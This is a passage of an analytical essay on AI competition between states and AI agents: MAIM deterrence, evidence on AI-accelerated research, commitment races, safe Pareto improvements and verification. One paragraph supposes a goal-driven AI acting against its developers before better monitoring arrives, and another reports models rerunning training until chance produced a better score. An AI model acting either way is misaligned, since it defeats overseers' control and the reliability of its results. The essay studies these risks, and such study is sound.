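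Under mutual assured destruction, the Cold War model for MAIM, a country with a second-strike capability can wait to act until it has been attacked. But MAIM's threat to sabotage an AI project is useless once the project has succeeded, so a government has to carry it out early and on incomplete evidence. MAIM therefore deters by threatening prevention, and it works best in Debs and Monteiro's open case, where everyone can see who is building what.

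The low cost of sabotage makes the threat easier to believe and attacks more tempting. In the first example, a fall in the chance of winning from 0.70 to just under 0.56 was enough to justify a war that cost each side 0.5. If fighting costs each side 0.05, a fall to just under 0.66 is enough. But while war settles the dispute for good in Powell's model, ruining a training run only gains the attacker weeks or months. The attacker then has to strike again, against a rival that is better prepared and angrier.

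Mazarr, who co-wrote a critique of MAIM with two RAND colleagues, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might even speed up its AI development if it thinks it can finish before the attack comes.

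The lack of a clear threshold seems the most serious of these objections. The number of targets seems a weaker one, because a saboteur might not need to hit hundreds of them if one project is far ahead of the rest. But no event as detectable as a nuclear test marks the day an AI system becomes able to do most of its developers' research. If each government sets a different threshold, a project can cross a rival's threshold without knowing it exists.

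Mueller sets out three ways a state can avert attacks on its AGI projects. It can harden or conceal its facilities so that attacks fail, deter attacks by threatening retaliation, or remove the reason for them by being open about its work or sharing the technology. These methods can conflict, because a hidden data centre is harder to bomb, but a rival that knows some are hidden will wonder what is in them. Threats of retaliation do little against sabotage that the attacker can deny.

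### Does AI capability jump?

All these arguments depend on capability growing fast enough to upset a bargain. The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

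METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

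Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. A model's capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
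2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Their agreement with Cotra's estimate is limited evidence, since people judge their own productivity poorly and each step of the estimate could be off by a good deal. With the lowest figure in METR's range, the same reasoning gives only a slight speed-up.

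The threat to a rival depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose two developers start level, then one doubles its pace while the other keeps the old one. After three years the faster one is three years ahead. If its pace instead doubles every year, to two, four and then eight times the old one, it makes 14 years of progress in those three years and is 11 years ahead. A rival could probably adjust to a steadily growing lead, but the compounding one looks much more like an explosion. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year.

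Compounding would go furthest if AI could do the research by itself, and in October 2026 it was not close. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a training method that matched the gains from a recent human method neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of those gains, but this fell to 15 per cent after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

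Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, even though their own reasoning identified this as misleading. Newer models whose training data probably described the human method still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

Epoch's test and METR's estimate are compatible, because an assistant can speed up a team of experts enormously and still fail when nobody is there to choose the problem and check the results. Epoch tested only one invention, and it reports that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. The results are therefore evidence against an explosion having already happened, but weak evidence about 2027. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 also leaves the question open. It describes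 a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI, but notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### From capability to power

In Powell's model, a state cares about its chance of winning a war, which an AI system's benchmark score affects only indirectly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. They take AI's potential seriously and are founding a research organization to study these bottlenecks, as well as the prospect of AI that improves itself.

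For example, a general who receives a brilliant plan still needs factories, trained crews and officers willing to follow it. If getting these takes five years, a jump in capability produces only a gradual shift in power, and the slow version of Powell's example shows that a bargain can survive such a shift.

Cyberweapons are the main exception. A small team with an excellent model could find and use flaws in a rival's power grid without reorganizing anything. Hendrycks and colleagues list a sudden, comprehensive attack on infrastructure among their possible "superweapons", but say it would leave the victim's nuclear deterrent intact. The capabilities most likely to arrive suddenly may therefore be able to do great harm but not to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating.

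Foreign governments also have to judge all this from outside. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. That makes commercial sense, but it leaves rival governments with an alarming conclusion and little way to check it. They can read that a leading American company is moving twice as fast, but they can't see most of the reasons for thinking so or tell whether the true figure is nearer to 1.1 or 2.9.

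### Shorter delays and stronger leapers

Liu's civilizations have to decide early because information and weapons take so long to travel between them. A civilization a hundred light-years from its neighbour sees it as it was a century ago, and a weapon travelling at almost the speed of light takes another century to arrive, so a preventive strike has to allow for two hundred years of unseen growth. Governments competing over AI can learn of a new model within hours and photograph a new data centre within days, so they lose little by waiting.

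Software progress is harder to see than a building, though. METR needed 11 weeks and a company's cooperation to measure a change that had been under way for about a year. If research sped up tenfold, a rival that took three months to notice would miss what would once have been two and a half years of progress. The comparison with Liu's universe therefore depends on how much can change between observations.

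Liu also assumes that the danger arises when a weak civilization overtakes a strong one. With AI, the strong party may be the one that suddenly improves, because whoever has the best models has the best help in building the next ones. The frightened party is then the weaker one, and its strike is less likely to work, but it may still attack. With the earlier costs, a state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 gets 3.5 by fighting now and at most 2.35 from peace, so it attacks although it will probably lose. But a state whose chance today is below about 0.2 does better by accepting peace, even if it expects to have no chance at all tomorrow. Preventive attacks by the weaker party are therefore a danger mainly while the race is close.

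Humans are the declining party relative to AI systems, but they are also building those systems. Developers who fear what a system will become can therefore train the next version more slowly or not at all, instead of having to either destroy the system or let it grow. Competition weakens this option, because a developer that stops can't make the others stop. Automating AI research also weakens it. AISI warns that faster research could outpace developers' ability to measure what their systems can do and to test safeguards.

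An AI system with goals of its own might also see itself as the declining party. If it expected better monitoring next year, or a successor with different goals, it might have its best chance to act against its developers now, even if that chance were poor. Developers would then face attempts by systems too weak to succeed. These attempts would be dangerous, but they would also give developers a warning that Liu's hunters never get.

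## Commitment races: the advantage of binding oneself first

In Powell's model, a declining state attacks because its rival can't bind itself to be generous later. In a commitment race, both sides can bind themselves, and they risk committing to incompatible demands.

### Schelling's house buyer

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* explains the advantage of binding oneself first. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He can tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit, but any buyer would say that. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now leave him worse off than walking away, so his claim is now true. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price because he made paying more a worse option for himself.

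This works only if the seller hears about the bet before making a similar one. If she has already bet that she won't accept less than $18,000, the two bets prevent a sale they both wanted. Schelling also noticed that a threat has no effect on someone who can't receive it, so being hard to reach can be an advantage.

In chicken, throwing the steering wheel out of the window is the equivalent of the bet. If the rival sees this and swerves, the driver gets 4 and the rival gets 1, using the payoffs from earlier. Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, pointed out that the driver has a problem if the rival isn't watching or has also thrown out the wheel.

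### Why both sides race

If neither driver can commit and both choose at random, they crash in one meeting out of 144, as before, and each gets 2.83 on average.

Now give both drivers detachable steering wheels. Suppose that when both try to throw theirs out first, there is a probability *x* that both succeed before either notices. Otherwise one of them is first, with equal chances, and the other swerves. Against a rival who is racing to commit, joining the race is worth

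2.5(1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 2.5 − 12.5*x*

and staying out is worth 1.

| Chance that both commit unseen | Joining the race | Staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.88 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 |

Against a rival who isn't racing, a driver who throws out the wheel gets 4 instead of 2.83. So when *x* is below 12 per cent, each driver does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If both race when *x* is 10 per cent, each gets 1.25 instead of 2.83, and they crash in one meeting out of ten. Above 12 per cent, the race becomes another game of chicken, in which each driver wants to be the only one racing.

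Delays in checking what the other side has done make such accidents more likely. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

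### Bullies with different ideas of fairness

Kokotajlo calls agents that choose purely by consequences both bullies and cowards, because they make threats as readily as they give in to them. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior, since even a coward will refuse to hand over lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. That concern may not be enough when the stakes are very high or when an agent doesn't expect to meet many others.

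Kokotajlo's main example involves two AIs that dislike bullying. Each thinks briefly about game theory, then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky split is fair and B thinks the Nash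 split is, their demands add up to 117 units, and each thinks the other is trying to take more than its fair share.

Either solution would have been far better for both AIs than war. They might have agreed on one if they had talked before modifying themselves, but each had a reason to commit before they talked.

### What "first" means

Being first in Kokotajlo's sense depends on what each agent knew when it chose, rather than on which agent chose earlier. If Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, neither gains the advantage and they clash. Alice can even be second to a commitment Bob hasn't made yet, if she predicts it and adapts her plans.

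An agent can therefore lose its advantage just by thinking. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that working out the basic incentives of a game already reveals something about what the other player will do. An agent that notices this may commit at once, before it finds a reason to back down, and so make one of its most important decisions when it understands the situation least.

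Cleverness can also be a disadvantage. A simple program that always demands 90 per cent is easy to predict, and a sophisticated agent that predicts this may accept 10 per cent rather than fight.

### Updatelessness

Some decision theorists think a well-designed agent could get the benefits of commitment without a device such as a bet or a detachable steering wheel. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw the evidence, even when the evidence makes another action look better.

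Soto explains this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid them $100 on heads. If it lands heads, they ask you for the $100. Paying at that point gains you nothing, so an ordinary agent refuses, even though a policy of paying was worth $450 on average before the toss. An updateless agent follows that policy and pays, even though it never promised to.

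In chicken, an updateless agent can drive on even after seeing its rival throw out the steering wheel. Suppose a share *s* of rivals drive on regardless, while the rest can see the agent's policy and adapt to it. Giving way scores 1 against every rival, because the adaptable ones drive on when they see that the agent will give way. Driving on scores 4 against adaptable rivals and −10 against stubborn ones, an average of 4 − 14*s*, so it is the better policy when *s* is below about 21 per cent.

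In a game of chicken, an agent that thinks stubborn rivals are rare will become stubborn itself, and two agents that both think so will crash whenever they meet. DiGiovanni (2023) argues more generally in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demands influence them, they are again playing chicken without seeing each other's moves, and they may have different beliefs about how it will go. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

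### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

In Chicken, a player can only hold firm or give in, but AI agents might be able to make much subtler commitments. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, models such commitments. In it, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, such as computing power or influence over the values of a successor they are training together. Each bargains through a program that takes in information about the other's program and produces a demand, along with a fallback in case the demands clash. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

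The model divides time at a moment *T*, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to. After *T* they state their demands. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. If not, each carries out its fallback, which may be war. Before *T*, an agent can do any of the following:

- commit to a program, or to a limit on which programs it will later choose;
- open or close an information channel, such as a server both sides trust, through which it would learn about the other's commitments;
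- prepare, by thinking more or by finding better ways to make its commitments credible.

It can make sense for Alice to close a channel when she has a good program in mind but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Bob could use the delay to commit to a very high demand, but he gains from this only if Alice hears about it and adapts. If she visibly closes her channel, he has no reason to make that commitment, which is Schelling's advantage of being hard to reach. Bob can close his channel too, and then neither knows what the other is committing to.

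Conditional programs seem to offer an easy way to avoid a clash, since Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. DiGiovanni's follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains that Bob might not want to look, because Alice can guess that anyone who looks is planning to adapt, which gives her a reason to demand more from them. Suppose Bob expects her to demand 80 per cent if he looks. Looking then guarantees him 20 per cent. If he demands half without looking, and a clash would leave him with nothing, he does better on average as long as a clash is less than 60 per cent likely. Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two programs clash, but Alice can demand more from such programs too.

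Game theorists usually predict that rational players will reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni doubts that they will here, because each agent has a reason to avoid finding out what the other will do, and so may not choose the best reply to it. Past behaviour may not help much either, since the agents' earlier dealings probably had lower stakes.

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact at a time. The last assumption leaves out reputation, which normally restrains the bullies in Kokotajlo's account. The model therefore suits a single enormous dispute better than everyday dealings between trading agents, which meet thousands of counterparts and can share information about them. DiGiovanni accepts that his argument resembles a commitment race but is wary of the label because it carries associations his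 argument doesn't need.

### Would capable agents see the trap?

One objection is that agents clever enough to rewrite themselves should notice that racing to commit leads to disaster. Kokotajlo replies that they have to decide whether to commit before they are wise enough to notice this. The group would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each agent gains by committing before the others do.

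Another objection is that people seldom fight over threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI might be able to do so just by changing its code. As a toddler, for example, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to make the threat binding.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in a reply to Soto's essay, that a rational agent should never need to avoid information, because it can learn a fact and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that the agent must decide in advance which facts may influence its actions. Letting its actions depend on the rival's lets it avoid a crash but makes it easier to exploit. The right balance depends on what rivals are like, so agents with different beliefs about rivals will strike different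 balances and may clash. An agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence solves the problem. A machine that gets better at Go will beat humans more easily, but a copy of itself will be just as hard to beat. Similarly, smarter bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. This argument shows only that intelligence might not help, since the methods of cooperation could still improve faster than the methods of getting a larger share. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences could coordinate easily without falling into commitment races. In 2023, DiGiovanni was more hopeful and expected smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but found the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

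One of those arguments is that an agent can discourage bullies by sometimes refusing to give way. A reader of Soto's essay suggested a version for chicken. If a driver meets a rival who has thrown out his steering wheel, and drives on with probability *y*, the rival's expected payoff is 4 − 14*y*. Once *y* is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent, the rival would have done better by agreeing that both should swerve. But this deters only a rival who takes the driver's policy into account before throwing out the wheel. DiGiovanni points out that the rival may have avoided looking at the driver's policy for the same reason that the driver avoided looking at his.

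### A solution and its flaw

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents have plenty of time to think before they commit. It concerns civilizations that never meet but can simulate each other. Such an agent only needs to commit before it simulates its rival, and it can postpone the simulation for as long as it likes.

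The post also proposes graded punishments, so that a small misjudgement doesn't lead to total war. In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each will destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51. The destruction stops when each has 47 per cent, so an overlap of 2 points wastes 6 per cent of the pie. Larger overlaps waste much more. Under equivalent rules, if each commits to 60 per cent, each ends up with 20, and if each commits to two thirds, nothing is left.

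Within days the author found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose an agent meets a rival that has turned itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", which will never change its demand. Punishing a rock gains nothing, so the agent is tempted to make an exception to its commitment and give in to any rival that became a rock before knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't encourage a rival who doesn't know about it. But if agents generally reason this way, those who become rocks before learning of the exception do best, and the race may start again. The author still thought that graded punishments could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

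A commenter replied that the refusal punishes the decision to become a rock, not the rock itself. The refusal deters only agents who can foresee it when they make that decision, and the author was unsure how often simpler minds could foresee what more complex ones would do.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Other researchers have tried to make clashes less harmful without settling who should get what. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as it would have been under their original plans, whatever those plans were.

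The last condition matters because the parties may disagree about what would have happened otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether two people should play chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would have played. If each person expects the other to swerve, both may turn down the money.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this difficulty with a version of chicken in which the second player has an extra option, to concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, so the second player would never normally choose it. Before playing, the two agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they bind themselves to act on the result in a fixed way:

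| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary play | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with a probability of five in twelve and swerve otherwise. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives to dare are unchanged, and in both games daring is the better choice when the other player's chance of daring is below one in six. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

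The agreement works only if there is something extra to share. In the chicken game used earlier, the largest possible total is the 6 that the drivers get when both swerve, so the agreement has to leave those payoffs at 3 each. Any even rescaling that keeps the 3s and raises the 1 would lower the 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest getting round such limits by having the players sell an outsider a security whose value depends on what they write. This makes an improvement possible in nearly every game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

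Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the next year. An AI might build a successor that hates a certain harmless pattern of dots about as much as it hates losing a data centre. A blackmailer could then threaten to print the dots. If the successor is just as likely to give in to this threat, and printing is slightly easier than sabotage, the blackmailer has a reason to prefer it. If the blackmailer carries out the threat, the original AI loses nothing it cared about.

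### Renegotiation

Renegotiation deals with demands that have already clashed. In DiGiovanni's example, A demands half the influence over a successor's values, while B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could instead use a program that makes the same demand but adds a clause for when the demands clash. If the other side has a similar clause, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. That outcome is still terrible, but it is better for both than a doomsday device going off. In a more ambitious version, they would simulate a war and honour the result.

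DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied how to build such programs. A summary of their work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, reports that if all players use certain of these programs, each does at least as well as it would under the peaceful deal it likes least.

A guarantee like that could make the players bolder. Suppose the two drivers know that a crash will give each of them 1, the same as a driver gets for swerving alone, instead of −10. Driving on is then never worse than swerving and sometimes better. So both may drive on every time, in which case each gets 1, compared with 2.83 in ordinary chicken.

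The remedy therefore works only if each side demands no more than it would have without it, and if the other side can be confident of this. DiGiovanni distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of this requirement. An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the weaker version. But if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse, the remedy has still raised its demand, and it fails the stronger version. Researchers don't yet agree on whether an agent has to meet the stronger version.

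### Slowing down

Making every commitment provisional at first could prevent some clashes. Suppose agents register their commitments on a shared system that records the time and makes them binding only after a minute. Alice registers "I drive on", and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen her commitment, registers the same thing. They have most of a minute to notice the clash, and Bob has a strong reason to withdraw because he can see that he was second.

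This wouldn't stop the race to be first, but it would remove most of the crashes. In the steering-wheel example, if *x* fell from 10 per cent to zero, each driver's average payoff would rise from 1.25 to 2.5, still slightly below the 2.83 they get when nobody can commit. The hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system, since an agent that can immediately bind itself elsewhere has an advantage over those that wait.

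Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that delay can also prevent good deals, because some are possible only while the future is uncertain. For example, two AI developers with equal chances of winning a race might agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth of the proceeds, but once one has won, it has no reason to sign. A rule against early commitments would prevent this kind of insurance along with the threats.

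Researchers are already building ways for AI agents to bind themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate contracts with each other and carry out the terms. Work on the dangers of such commitments is at an earlier stage. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions an initial report on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and says a shortage of staff is slowing the research.

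For now, an AI agent's commitment is usually only as firm as its owner's, because the owner can rewrite its instructions. That offers some protection, but owners can give up that control. A company could deploy a purchasing agent with a fixed maximum price and then refuse to answer messages until the sale was over, which is close to what Schelling's house buyer did.

### How this differs from the dark forest

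Both arguments reward whoever acts first, but they differ on almost everything else:

| | Dark forest | Commitment race |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong with messages | Nobody believes a promise of peace | Everybody believes a threat |
| Being noticed | Gets a civilization killed | Makes a commitment effective |
| Purpose of acting first | To destroy the other side | To get a larger share from it |
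| Missing information | The parties can't get it | The parties may refuse to look |
| Reply to a frightening opponent | Attack | Give way, unless already committed |

Liu's civilizations would be safer if they could make binding promises, because two peaceful ones could each give up the ability to attack. In a commitment race, however, better ways of binding oneself can make matters worse, as the detachable steering wheels did. A device that enforces promises of peace will also enforce threats, unless its designers can restrict what agents use it for.

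Liu's hunters succeed by destroying a neighbour, but an agent in a commitment race wants a concession, so it has failed if it has to carry out its threat. The race can therefore end peacefully, though perhaps very unfairly, whenever one side visibly commits before the other does. Unlike Liu's hunters, the agents also share an interest in limiting the damage, because each needs the other to survive long enough to hand something over.

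The trilogy also contains such a commitment. Luo Ji's threat to broadcast the aliens' location protects Earth for decades, because they believe he would carry it out even though it would probably doom humanity as well. In *Death's End* he hands control of the broadcast to a gentler successor, Cheng Xin. The aliens attack within minutes because they judge, correctly, that she won't send it.

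## What each side can see: verification and concealment

When Cheng Xin took over the broadcast, the aliens had to judge her capability (whether her transmitter worked), her intention (whether she wanted to use it) and her promise (whether she would still use it once an attack had begun). A rival can often check one of these without being able to check the others. The aliens knew that the transmitter worked, but they attacked because they judged that she was unlikely to use it.

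In Liu's forest, civilizations can't verify what they hear about each other, because news is out of date, a liar can send any message, and a promise doesn't bind the sender's descendants. Baliga and Sjöström showed that even cheap talk can prevent some arms races, but *Dark Forest Theory* assumes that no signal of any kind changes the probability that its sender is hostile. This assumption is much stronger than distrust of words, because it covers acts as well.

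### Signals an aggressor wouldn't copy

A costly signal is an act that a hostile party would lose too much by imitating. Ou proves when such a signal can distinguish a peaceful civilization from a hostile one. A peaceful sender must lose no more by sending it than it gains from being trusted, and a hostile sender must lose at least as much as it would gain.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a civilization, whether it is peaceful or hostile, and it can scrap its long-range weapons where others can see. A peaceful civilization loses only 4 by doing so, because it never meant to use them. A hostile one loses 15, because it also gives up its conquests. Only the peaceful civilization gains by disarming, so its neighbours can infer from its disarmament that it is peaceful. But if a hostile civilization values trust at 20, perhaps because it could rearm in secret and surprise a trusting neighbour,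 it will disarm too, and its neighbours won't be able to tell the two types apart this way.

Andrew Kydd applied this idea to states in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). He argued that a state that only wants security can show this by keeping its arsenal smaller than an aggressor could accept. This involves some risk, but an aggressor that copied it would have to give up or postpone its plans. Kydd was replying to the many theorists of international relations who held that states can never be sure of each other's motives and so have to prepare for the worst. *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, which he published the same year, adds other evidence of a state's motives, including how it treats its minorities and whether it passes up easy gains by leaving weak neighbours alone.

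Mikhail Gorbachev gave a signal of this kind at the United Nations in December 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe. Invaders need such units far more than defenders do, and Western governments could observe the withdrawal.

Signals like this do less to calm the fear of a rival's growth, but they still give some protection if the rival's intentions change, because rebuilding a tank division takes time and other countries can see it happening. States can also see when a neighbour is leaving them alone, but restraint is hard to observe between the stars, where a civilization that chooses not to attack looks just like empty space.

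### The cosmic safety notice

In *Death's End*, people who expect an attack from the stars look for a "safety notice", a way to convince every distant observer that the solar system is harmless. A broadcast wouldn't work, because a liar could send it too. The novel's solution is to slow light, as described earlier, to below 16.7 kilometres a second, so that nothing can escape the Sun's gravity. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang has written an essay on the safety notice problem.

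Observers can't tell from the notice what the people inside want. Even if those people were murderous, they couldn't get out, and neither could their descendants, however clever they became. By permanently giving up the ability to leave, a civilization makes its intentions and promises irrelevant. The sacrifice is large, because the civilization is trapped and light inside the barrier moves too slowly for ordinary computers to work.

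*Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021) treats the notice as one of four strategies in the trilogy that show how Chinese strategic thinking differs from Western thinking. The notice seems a poor example of this difference, because the American strategist Schelling had argued decades earlier that a party's power over an adversary can depend on its power to bind itself.

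### Reassurance from the country in the lead

Governments competing over AI have nothing as final as slowed light. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do instead if it seemed likely to get very powerful AI well before anyone else. Rivals might fear that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and end their existence as independent states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". Such an advantage may be impossible, but a government that believed otherwise might start a preventive war.

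Two problems make reassurance harder here than it was for Gorbachev. One is that a penalty or reputation that restrains the United States today may not restrain it once it is much more powerful. The other is that its intentions may change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Patell and Guest sort the possible signals by when the leader pays for them:

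| Signal | When the leader pays | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks its promise | Only if the penalty is larger than the gain from aggression |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible costs, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund for keeping its promise | Only if the deposit is larger than the gain |

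A simplified version of their model shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by trampling its rivals, a restrained leader would gain nothing, and a preventive war would leave either of them 20 worse off. A restrained leader will sacrifice up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one will sacrifice up to 120, because the war would also deprive it of the 100. The aggressive leader can therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one is willing to make. Disarmament worked in the earlier example because, unlike burning money, it took away what the aggressor wanted.

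A penalty of at least 100 for breaking the promise would lead both kinds of leader to keep it, so the rival would be safe without ever learning which kind it faced. But so large a penalty may be hard to impose. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments might have no means of punishing a country that dominated them. A deposit has a similar weakness, since a sum that would hurt to lose now could be trivial once AI had made the economy many times larger.

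Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of them in a country outside its control and still use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking the rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

Another proposal is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. Its owner would want to be able to fake the signs of an attack so that it could fire first, and the enemy would want to hide a real attack from the weapon's sensors. A weapon that shuts down whenever it crosses a certain border is easier to trust, because it only has to detect its location rather than which side started the war. Either kind would reassure a rival only if it made up enough of the arsenal and the rival could check that nobody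 was building unrestricted replacements.

More ordinary measures could start sooner. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Congress could demand a larger say over first strikes, though the wording would need care. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by leading them to think such weapons were coming.

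No single measure is likely to be enough, but incomplete reassurance may still prevent a war. Suppose a rival thinks that being trampled would be five times as bad as fighting a preventive war, so it attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20 per cent. It sees an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a 28 per cent chance of being trampled, so it would attack. If diplomacy, congressional oversight and a deposit of chips lower the chance of abuse to 35 per cent, the total falls to 19.6 per cent and the rival holds back.

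As AI improves, though, the first two figures may rise. If both reached 100 per cent, the last would have to fall below 20 per cent, so measures that once reassured a rival might stop working within a year. Patell and Guest accept that restraint is hard to make credible once rivals are certain the United States will have the advantage. They recommend weighing restraint against other strategies, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities or not building superintelligence at all.

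### What inspectors could learn from chips and data centres

To rely on limits built into American AI, a rival would have to verify both that the systems it has heard of can't or won't help to trample it and that there are no capable systems it hasn't heard of.

Inspecting data centres would help. The largest ones need so much electricity and cooling that they are difficult to hide, and an inspector who knows how many chips a site contains can work out the largest training run it could have completed in a given time. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40 per cent of that in practice. In a hundred days they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

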